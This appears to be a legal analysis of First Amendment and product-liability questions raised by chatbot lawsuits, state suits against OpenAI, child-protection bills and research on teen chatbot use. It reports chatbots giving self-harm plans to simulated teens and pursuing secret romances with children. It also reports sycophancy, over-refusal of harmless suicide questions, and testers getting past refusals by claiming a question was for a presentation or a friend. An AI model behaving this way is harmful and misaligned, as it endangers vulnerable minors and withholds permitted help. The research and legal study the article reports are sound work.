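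Garcia had argued that speech requires a human who intends to convey a message. Conway agreed with the defendants that this test comes from cases about conduct, such as burning a flag, but she held that ordinary speech also has to be expressive. She took guidance from Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which posts qualify. Character.AI's output seemed to Conway more like the work of that tool. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage."

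Conway declined to decide in the company's favor but left it free to try again with evidence. This refusal is the weakest part of the order. Barrett had asked whether a platform expresses itself, and she left the question open. But Conway had just allowed the company to argue for its users, who wanted to read the characters' replies whether or not the company was expressing anything. Conway never explained why the users' right should depend on the company's.

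Conway ruled separately on whether Character.AI was a product. Florida law makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, but courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and the defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the absence of any way to exclude indecent material. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the design. A company could answer that every conversation depends on the design, so the distinction might let a plaintiff relabel almost any complaint about words as a design defect.

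Conway let Garcia's claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices go forward but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, based on allegations that the model originated there and that Google had knowingly helped a company distribute a dangerous app.

### The criticism and the settlement

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes Conway as ruling "in the teeth of law and logic," and Calvert called the result unfortunate in his article for AEI. Law professor Eric Goldman is more precise about the problem in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought Conway was plainly uncomfortable with the subject and pointed to the words "at this stage." He also criticized the defense, because the company's First Amendment role was hard to identify if it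 was neither the listener nor, by its own account, the publisher.

A company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (June 2025), FIRE urged Conway to let Character Technologies appeal at once. FIRE warned that private plaintiffs could otherwise use lawsuits to make developers remove views they disliked. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order, which does not bind any other judge.

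The question has come up in other suits, including one over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company denied knowing what the gunman planned or having a duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

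Defamation suits raise the question less directly, because a plaintiff must claim that the output made a false statement about him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements he attributes to its AI. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses how Starbuck might prove "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Public figures have to prove this only because the First Amendment requires it. If a court held that model output is not speech, Google could lose that protection, and carelessness might be enough to make it liable.

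### What a state could do if this view won

If the First Amendment did not apply to a chatbot's replies, a law regulating them would face only rational-basis review, and most of the objections that defeated earlier child-protection laws would no longer apply. A state could ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 if legislators reasonably believed that the chatbots made some children lonelier. It would not have to prove the harm, which California failed to do for video games. It also would not matter that the state had left similar films and novels alone, or that parents could have used controls built into the app.

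Salib would still require a genuine and legitimate reason for limiting what people may read from a model. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on using a model as a tool for one's own speech, as courts do to limits on loudspeakers. A girl writing a story with a chatbot could rely on that test if a law stopped the chatbot from helping her.

A user's own messages would remain fully protected on any of these views. A state would therefore still have to defend a bill like New York's, which would suspend some companion chatbots after a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, as a restriction on the user's speech. The same is true of a ban on publishing an essay that a user had drafted with a chatbot's help and adopted as her own.

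A vague law could still fail even if model output isn't speech, because the rule against vagueness comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process and covers businesses that aren't speaking. Judges apply the rule less strictly to such businesses, however, so a ban on "emotionally manipulative" chatbots would have a better chance of surviving than if the replies were speech.

Political control is the most serious problem with this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI system to defeat every politician who wants to regulate AI, then leaves it to write and post thousands of attacks. A state might reasonably ban that, but it could also forbid chatbots to criticize the governor, and it is unclear whether Salib's test for readers would prevent this. He notes that courts sometimes reject limits on receiving information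 when the limits are "narrowly partisan or political." Yet in *Mandel*, his main precedent, the Supreme Court let the government keep a man out of the country under a law aimed at his politics. At a September panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC called government control over information probably the largest First Amendment danger in AI. She also said "there's no extreme answer" and thought some of what developers do is expressive.

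## The view that a chatbot is a product

Many people who sue chatbot companies try to avoid the question of whether a reply is speech. They argue that the company sold a dangerous product and should pay for the injuries it caused, as a car maker pays when its brakes fail. On this view, courts and legislatures can regulate how a company designs, tests and sells a chatbot without regulating the ideas in its replies. Judge Conway accepted a version of this argument in *Garcia* when she let product claims over the design of Character.AI go forward. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, called the ruling a "tidal shift" for developers who rush their models to market.

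The ruling may also affect companies that only supply a model. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), Conway let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia alleged that Character.AI depended on Google's models and infrastructure.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A company that sells a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, a rule known as strict liability. The usual justification is that the maker knows most about the danger and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. A negligence claim instead requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that the defect or the carelessness caused the injury.

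A product has a design defect if the maker's plan for it makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. Courts use two main tests, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on both. One test is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida alleges that nobody expects a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence." The other is whether the risks outweigh the benefits, and many courts also ask whether the maker could have used a safer design. Florida counts the extinction of humanity among the risks, citing OpenAI's own statements. Its proposed safer design, a ChatGPT without "the harm-causing features," is too vague to help a jury. Florida also describes the defect mainly by what ChatGPT tells people, which weakens its claim that the case is about design.

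Even a well-designed product may need a warning about a hazard that its users would not notice. In its failure-to-warn claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI never told people that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or cause addiction and "cognitive decline" in teenagers. If OpenAI disputes those effects, it can object to the warning on the same grounds that social media companies have used against health labels.

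Florida alleges that OpenAI was negligent in failing to design ChatGPT safely, test it adequately and warn of its risks. It also alleges gross negligence, claiming that chief executive Sam Altman pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review although the company's scientists had urged precautions. The testing claim depends least on speech because it concerns what the company did before customers used the product.

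### Poisonous mushrooms and a school shooting

American courts have usually refused to apply product liability to the contents of books, films and games. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. The judges reasoned that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that authors might withhold useful knowledge if they had to pay for every innocent mistake. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

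The court distinguished earlier rulings that had treated aeronautical charts as products. It compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about using a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its maker designed it to do. A chatbot that discusses the fall of Rome is much more like a book, but one that looks at a photograph of a mushroom and says it is edible seems closer to the compass, because it assesses the user's particular mushroom. OpenAI's marketing may strengthen the comparison to a compass, since Florida alleges that the company has advertised ChatGPT for diagnosing crop problems, fixing cars and managing users' health care.

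*James v. Meow Media* (2002) arose from a 1997 shooting at a high school near Paducah, Kentucky, where 14-year-old Michael Carneal killed three girls. Their parents sued the makers of violent video games he had played, the makers of the film *The Basketball Diaries*, and several websites. The Sixth Circuit held that the companies could not have foreseen that he would murder his classmates, so they owed the victims no duty of care. It also held that the ideas and images in games and films are not products, and warned that liability would raise serious First Amendment problems.

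In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reports. But the game makers never heard from Carneal, whereas a chatbot company receives every message its users type. If a user discusses an attack beforehand, a company that scans messages for signs of danger, or could easily do so, will find it harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

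Families have also lost suits claiming that a relative died imitating something in the media. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), the Fifth Circuit threw out a jury's award to the family of a 14-year-old who died after apparently trying a dangerous practice that the magazine had described. The judges held that the article had not incited him.

### The speed filter and the social media trials

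In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which showed the user's current speed on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that the company knew this but kept the filter.

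The trial judge dismissed the parents' suit under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's posts. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) because the parents had sued Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users said. The parents' claim did not depend on whether anyone had sent the photograph.

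*Lemmon* gives plaintiffs a model, but the court did not consider the First Amendment. Section 230 may be a smaller obstacle in chatbot suits, where courts have already rejected it as a defense (The Next Web, June 2026).

The suits over social media addiction tested the idea on more complicated products. In 2023 the federal judge handling many of them, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product and instead considered each feature separately. She let the plaintiffs proceed with claims over weak age checks, weak parental controls, and tools that made it hard to limit one's time or delete an account. But she held that the First Amendment protects a company's choice of when to send notifications it wrote itself. That holding makes it harder to sue over a companion chatbot that messages a teenager late at night.

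In the parallel California state litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims but allowed negligence claims over the same features. Plaintiffs can therefore win without persuading a judge that an app is a product. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico returned verdicts against Meta and Google over harm to minors, worth a combined $381 million according to The Next Web. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix call the agreement a landmark, and it may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI, but it doesn't establish that the states' claims against Meta would have survived an appeal.

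### The states against Character.AI and OpenAI

Early in 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company. Its claims against Character.AI come mainly from consumer protection and privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the company modeled its characters to simulate friendship and trust, that children could easily get around its age limits and filters, and that it did not disclose that characters might claim to be real when talking to children. Kentucky also cites a girl who mentioned about 50 times that she wanted to kill herself, and alleges that the app neither notified her parents nor directed her to help. Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats.

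Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the ten counts are for product liability and calls them the most consequential. The others allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a claim that the defendant has harmed the community's health or safety. One count relies on the rules of COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, and alleges that ChatGPT collects data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. OpenAI used that count as grounds to move the case to federal court. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court for lack of jurisdiction.

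On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would take effect before a trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to bar Florida minors from ChatGPT, limit the chatbot's use of first-person language, stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, and forbid OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) notes that OpenAI might respond by withdrawing some services from Florida.

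Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Each sued in its own courts under its consumer protection law and also alleged a public nuisance, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). The states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion. Arizona also claims that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Texas has sued on similar grounds, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

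The states' consumer protection claims are probably their safest, because they concern what OpenAI told customers about ChatGPT. Florida, for example, objects to the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, and a state could bring the same claim against a publisher that lied about its books. A judge could order OpenAI to withdraw the statement without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its replies are speech.

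But that theory would not justify everything Florida wants. Keeping every minor off ChatGPT would also stop a 15-year-old from asking why the Roman Republic fell. Judges are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before a trial has found it unlawful. To get such a ban, Florida would probably have to show that the replies are not speech or that nothing narrower would protect children.

OpenAI says no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack. In its response to Florida's suit, quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, it listed an age-prediction tool, a more protective mode for minors and users whose age is uncertain, and tools for parents. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

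These safeguards help OpenAI defend against negligence claims, since they are evidence of care. They could hurt it on design-defect claims, because they show that a safer chatbot was possible. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, since companies might then hesitate to make repairs. But plaintiffs may often use the repair to show that it was feasible, if the company denies this.

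In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks Florida's suit will probably give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show legislators which practices to ban, whether or not the state wins. State judges may well disagree about product liability. If one of them orders OpenAI to change ChatGPT's replies, the company can raise the First Amendment and eventually ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review the ruling.

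### Five features of a chatbot

The product theory works only if a plaintiff can separate the design from the content. One test is whether plaintiffs can describe the defect in each feature they blame without mentioning what anyone said.

Missing age checks are easy to describe as a product defect. Florida alleges that a child can open a ChatGPT account by entering a false date of birth. A jury can understand this without reading a conversation, and OpenAI's age-prediction tool suggests a safer design. Explaining the injury is harder. A program that only does algebra needs no age check, so the plaintiff must tell the jury what made ChatGPT unsafe for children. Mandatory checks would also burden adult users.

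Memory of past chats is probably the feature that best fits the product theory. ChatGPT can store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, and according to Florida this feature was on by default. Sewell Setzer's mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such a memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). A plaintiff can describe what the software stores, how long it keeps it and whether anyone agreed to this. The remedy is also simple, since a company can turn memory off for minors or delete their records. Such a claim resembles COPPA and California's SB 976, which limit the use of a child's data.

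OpenAI could answer that memory shapes the replies themselves. Without it, a girl writing a story with the chatbot would have to reintroduce her characters every evening. That is a real loss, but a judge could reasonably treat it as a side effect of the rule, which would apply whatever her story was about.

For **claims to be human**, the answer depends on how the chatbot makes the claim. Character.AI's characters stammered and appeared to pause while typing, and the company could remove those habits without changing any idea the characters expressed. But if a character tells a child that it is a real person, the plaintiff has to quote that statement. The lawsuit may still succeed, because the statement is false and concerns the product itself. A pirate in a story who says he is a pirate deceives nobody, however, so a judge would have to separate fiction from answers to sincere questions.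 Florida's proposed limit on first-person language does not make this distinction. A chatbot that writes "I think" has not claimed to be human, and a court enforcing the limit would be editing the wording of ordinary conversations.

Sycophancy, the developers' term for a chatbot's agreement with whatever the user says, can look like an engineering fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a training change that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers can also measure sycophancy on any subject by asking the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and checking whether the answer changes.

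But agreement is only sometimes a defect. A chatbot should agree with a student who says that Rome fell in 476, but not with a frightened boy who says that his parents are poisoning him. To decide whether a chatbot should have disagreed, a jury must often decide whether the user was right. Suppose a teenager writes that he is gay and content, and the chatbot tells him that this is fine. Juries might differ on whether the reply was kind or sycophantic. In *Chiles* the Supreme Court objected to a Colorado law because it favored one view on that subject, and a verdict could just as easily do the same. Plaintiffs would have a safer claim if they argued that a company released an update without testing it for flattery, or ignored the test results.

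**Failure to stop a conversation about self-harm** is the hardest defect to separate from content, because the duty to act begins only when the user raises a particular subject. The plaintiff must therefore quote the user, though she may not have to quote the chatbot. Kentucky could fault Character.AI for failing to alert the girl's parents even if all the chatbot's replies had been harmless. This duty is more like a school counselor's than a manufacturer's.

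A rule that cuts off the conversation also silences the user, who may have nobody else to talk to. Requiring a crisis number or an alert to a parent restricts less speech, though an alert could endanger a child whose parents are the problem. A state might persuade a judge that the danger to life justifies such a rule, but it could not honestly call the rule content-neutral.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act to resolve the dispute over what counts as a product. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express promise about the product. Companies that deploy someone else's system could also be liable if they substantially changed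 or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could pass stronger laws.

The bill would remove the doubt that led Judge Kuhl to dismiss strict liability claims against social media companies, but the constitutional question would remain. After *Chiles*, speech keeps its protection under a new label, so a developer sued under the act could still argue that a verdict punished it for protected speech.

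### Whether damages can violate the First Amendment

A private lawsuit can restrict speech as much as a criminal law does. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over small errors in a civil rights advertisement that did not name him. Alabama's courts had held that the First Amendment did not apply to a dispute between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed because the courts had used state power to enforce state law. It noted that the award was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, a difference that might reasonably make a newspaper fear a civil suit more than a prosecution.

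*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) applied the same principle to a claim for emotional distress. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers," and a jury awarded the Marine's father millions of dollars. A federal appeals court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court affirmed 8–1. The signs addressed public issues, and jurors deciding whether speech was "outrageous" could punish opinions they disliked. Jurors deciding whether a chatbot is "unreasonably dangerous" could likewise punish replies about abortion or war that they dislike.

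Supporters of product suits can answer that general laws apply to speakers too. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it, because the law on promises binds everyone. California's supreme court had already gone further in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered prizes to listeners who found a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The court upheld an award to the man's family and held that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it.

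But *Snyder* also involved a general law, and the church still won because the father's injury came from what the signs said. A better answer is that the Court in *Snyder* stressed public debate. A private conversation between a chatbot and a suicidal child contributes little to public debate, and states have more freedom to award damages over private matters. Justice Gorsuch's contrast in *Chiles* between Colorado's ban and malpractice suits also helps, because a negligence suit against a chatbot company, like a malpractice suit, requires proof of a breach and an injury. Strict liability is more doubtful, since the Supreme Court has refused to let states impose liability for defamation without some fault.

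Even if the suit can go forward, the jury may not be able to award damages for all of the harm. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won damages for all their losses from a civil rights boycott in which some people had committed violence. The Supreme Court held that they could recover only the losses caused by the violence, because the First Amendment protected the nonviolent boycott. If it also protects a chatbot's replies, a jury would have to separate the harm caused by a missing age check or a stored profile from the harm caused by the words.

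## The view that child rules can stand even if output is speech

Some defenders of chatbot laws are willing to concede that a chatbot's replies are speech. They argue that states have always had more power over what reaches children than over what reaches adults, and that the usual First Amendment tests allow states to use that power in some cases. This argument would still apply if courts ruled that model output is protected. But a state that relies on it has to justify its law, so the evidence of harm matters.

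### From pornography sites to chatbots

Thayer (2026) makes the argument in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He starts from Justice Thomas's principle in *Paxton* that a power includes the ordinary means of exercising it. Thomas's examples included the proof of age that Texas requires for alcohol, tobacco and tattoos. Thayer takes the principle to cover any product a state may restrict offline. For chatbots, he suggests that the underlying power could be consumer protection. States may protect children from unfair and deceptive business practices, so in his view they may require a chatbot company to find out which customers are children.

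Thayer would require every AI system to make users open an account, to check their ages at sign-up, and to link a child's account to a parent's. He compares this to the rule that a landowner must fence a swimming pool because children will predictably wander in. He argues that a law covering all chatbots would not depend on content, so a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. He thinks age checks would pass that test because tools like OpenAI's age prediction have made them much easier since *Reno*.

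Texas, however, was using its power to keep from children particular material they had no right to see. Consumer protection law lets a state punish deception, but it does not let a state keep children from truthful answers about history or asthma, which they have a right to read. Thayer partly concedes this, writing that most AI applications do not mainly distribute obscenity and advising legislators to avoid content-based rules. Oddly, under his solution a law would qualify for the easier test by restricting more speech, including that of an algebra tutor that has harmed nobody. The law could still fail intermediate scrutiny because it is so broad.

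Thayer also plays down the loss of anonymity. He says people want to be anonymous because they fear retaliation or ostracism, and a robot can't do either to them. But Justice Kagan worried in *Paxton* that a website's records could reach other people, and that concern applies to conversations with a robot too. In *If You Love Something, Let It Go*, a student article in a North Carolina law journal, Pedro (2025) notes that hackers have already obtained images of identity documents that the messaging service Discord collected for age checks.

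Pedro thinks *Paxton* "strongly supports" age checks aimed at sexually explicit chatbot conversations, but finds rules against general harm much harder to defend because users have a right to read the replies. FIRE, which opposes the laws, makes a similar argument that the government may not regulate a chatbot's speech because it considers the speech misleading or harmful. *Brown* supports that view for every subject but sex. Pedro adds that a company can program a chatbot to avoid certain conversations, but a social network cannot control its users that way. If a company can remove the sexual material for minors, a state has less reason to shut them out of everything else.

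### Sexual role-play with a child

CHILD USA, a nonprofit that works on child protection law, would treat a chatbot that sexually exploits a child much like an adult who solicits a child, whose solicitation is not protected speech. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general similarly warned AI companies that conduct unlawful for humans "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine."

CHILD USA cites a Washington Post columnist who found that Snapchat's My AI told a user posing as 13 how to make her "first time" with a 31-year-old man special. *AB 2023* (2026), a staff analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that parents have told attorneys general about chatbots with adult personas that pursued romances with children and instructed them to keep the relationship secret.

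The comparison with solicitation fits some of these conversations better than others. The law punishes a person who solicits a child because he is trying to bring about a real act. A chatbot cannot meet the child, and perhaps nobody at the company wanted the conversation to happen. But if a chatbot encourages a girl to have sex with a real man, the danger to her is much the same as if a person had written the words. A state could reasonably punish a company that knew its product did this to minors and left it running.

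For explicit role-play that stays on the screen, *Ginsberg* is a simpler basis because it doesn't require the state to prove harm. Companies might cite *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, in which the Supreme Court protected virtual images partly because no child took part in making them, but a real child does take part in a sexual role-play.

Neither argument covers a chaste romance. A chatbot that calls a 14-year-old its girlfriend has not produced anything obscene, and novelists write love stories for readers that age. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless claimed that their bill covered only narrow, "abhorrent" content that would probably make an adult liable for saying it to a child. But the bill would also have required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies and replies that discourage a child from taking a break,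 and an uncle who flatters his niece and begs her to stay for one more game has not broken any law.

### A friend that remembers

CHILD USA also argues that chatbots differ in form from published works. A web page can show a child something harmful, but a chatbot keeps up a conversation, recalls earlier ones and imitates friendship. Thayer makes the same point against comparing chatbots to libraries. A librarian, he says, does not encourage a child to fall in love with her and hide it from his parents. He adds that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. The diary comparison gives his argument little support, since few people would want the government to regulate diaries.

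If the argument is right, it answers an objection that helped defeat California in *Brown*. The state had restricted violent video games but not cartoons, though its own expert had found the same effects in children who watched cartoons. A state could explain why it regulates companion chatbots but not novels, without disapproving of any idea. Ambrose doubts that the attachment is new, because children have long formed one-sided bonds with characters such as Elmo. She cites research suggesting that these bonds give children a safe way to explore their personalities. But unlike Elmo, a chatbot can respond to what a particular child has told it, such as that she quarreled with her mother.

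Whether that difference hurts children is a question of fact. The questions judges asked about violent games apply here too: whether the product causes the harm, how large the effect is, and whether other media have the same effect.

### Counting users and counting people in distress

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on the definition. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, estimated that 72 percent of those aged 13 to 17 use them, under a definition broad enough to include someone who tells ChatGPT about his day. A report by Minnesota's attorney general, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts the figure at about half, with 11 percent using companions daily.

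McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that the results depended heavily on the definition used. A real person asked for help with a psychological problem in 0.21 percent of the conversations, while 4.90 percent touched on mental health in any way. They did not separate minors from adults.

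The best survey of young people's use is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, about 60 percent of them minors after weighting. Overall, 19.2 percent of respondents had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those users, 91.7 percent called the advice at least somewhat helpful and 63.3 percent had told nobody about it. People who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely to have asked a chatbot, so chatbots are not simply replacing doctors. The survey did not cover what the chatbots had said or whether anyone's condition had improved.

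In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, more than a million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in roughly 560,000. The company did not give separate figures for minors, and neither number shows that ChatGPT made anyone worse. In a 2023 federal survey, a fifth of high school students had considered attempting suicide, so any product that most teenagers use will have many suicidal users.

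### Researchers who pose as teenagers

Other researchers have tested what chatbots say to users who seem to be children in trouble. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) review this work in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They work for Crisis Text Line, which offers support from human counselors, so they have some stake in the subject, but they report results both favorable and unfavorable to chatbots.

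The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested a chatbot using the profile of a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44 percent of the time, including a detailed suicide plan. When it refused, the researchers often got an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend. Common Sense Media found that most chatbots offered crisis resources to simulated teenagers. Newer models had become much better at responding to plain statements such as "I want to end it," but they still missed hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk about suicide.

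Companion chatbots did worse than general ones in several of these tests. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten public therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful ideas. Zuromski and colleagues report that in one such test, a girl said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity," and 30 percent of the chatbots supported her.

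This evidence avoids the usual problem of causation, because the chatbot plainly produced the reply. But a court cannot learn from it how often real children get such replies or what happens to them afterward. The researchers were adults working from scripts, many only one message long, and some were trying to get past the safeguards. None of the studies in the review examined real conversations between minors and chatbots. The results also go out of date as companies release new models.

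Chatbots can also be too cautious. Some have refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" In another study, only 4 percent of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. A law that punished only dangerous answers would make such refusals more common.

### Warmth, loneliness and dependence

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on the simulated-relationship argument. They recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 and published their analysis plan in advance. Everyone read two short conversations in which a chatbot gave similar advice to a student whose classmates had ignored his or her ideas. In one, the chatbot used affectionate language ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the other, it sounded neutral and pointed out that AI has no feelings.

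Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8 percent chose the affectionate version and 13.8 percent the neutral one. Parents also preferred the affectionate version, but by a smaller margin, 53.4 to 28.8 percent. On a five-point scale, children rated their emotional closeness to the affectionate chatbot at 3.62 and to the neutral one at 2.83. They also trusted the affectionate chatbot more.

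This is good evidence that style alone changes how children feel about a chatbot, since the researchers varied the style and randomized the order. But feeling close to a chatbot isn't an injury, and the children read the conversations instead of having them. Kim and colleagues describe the two versions as similarly helpful because the difference was not statistically significant, but the children's average helpfulness rating was 0.41 points higher for the affectionate version, a wider gap than the one for trust. A state that required chatbots to sound neutral might make them seem less helpful to children.

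The children who preferred the affectionate version also had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one. Kim and colleagues think these children may be more at risk of relying on a chatbot. The finding also illustrates why surveys that link companion use to loneliness are weak evidence of harm. If lonely children are drawn to affectionate chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than other children even if the chatbots do them no harm. The video game industry made the same objection to research on violent games.

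Random assignment can separate the two explanations, but the main trials have studied adults. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so the trial did not establish that heavy use made them lonelier.

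A 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues has stronger evidence on flattery. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more certain that they were right in a dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. These participants were also adults. Ambrose emphasizes the study's finding that people prefer sycophantic models, which she takes as a reason to leave sycophancy alone. The committee's staff think this preference gives companies a reason to keep a harmful feature.

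Most of what researchers know about teenagers' dependence on chatbots comes from Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that teenagers' posts matched the six components of behavioral addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and conflict with other parts of life. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted posts relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, including disruption to school and friendships. These posts help describe what dependence is like, but they can't show how common it is, because people who feel fine about a chatbot have little reason to post about it.

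Even the measurement of AI dependence is unsettled. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that the standard questionnaires did not match well with young adults' own judgments. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a July 2026 review, concludes that researchers have documented dependence and the displacement of human contact in some groups but have not measured either as a causal effect across a population.

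### Evidence of benefit

Benefits matter legally because a court will ask what speech a rule would take away from children. For minors, the benefits are no better documented than the harms. The strongest trials tested chatbots that clinicians designed to deliver a particular therapy, and a good result for one of those does not show that a companion app would help. Even for these therapy chatbots, studies of teenagers are scarce. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of health chatbots for "adolescents and young adults," included people up to age 39. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* reports short-term improvements in some studies of adolescents but casts doubt on whether they last.

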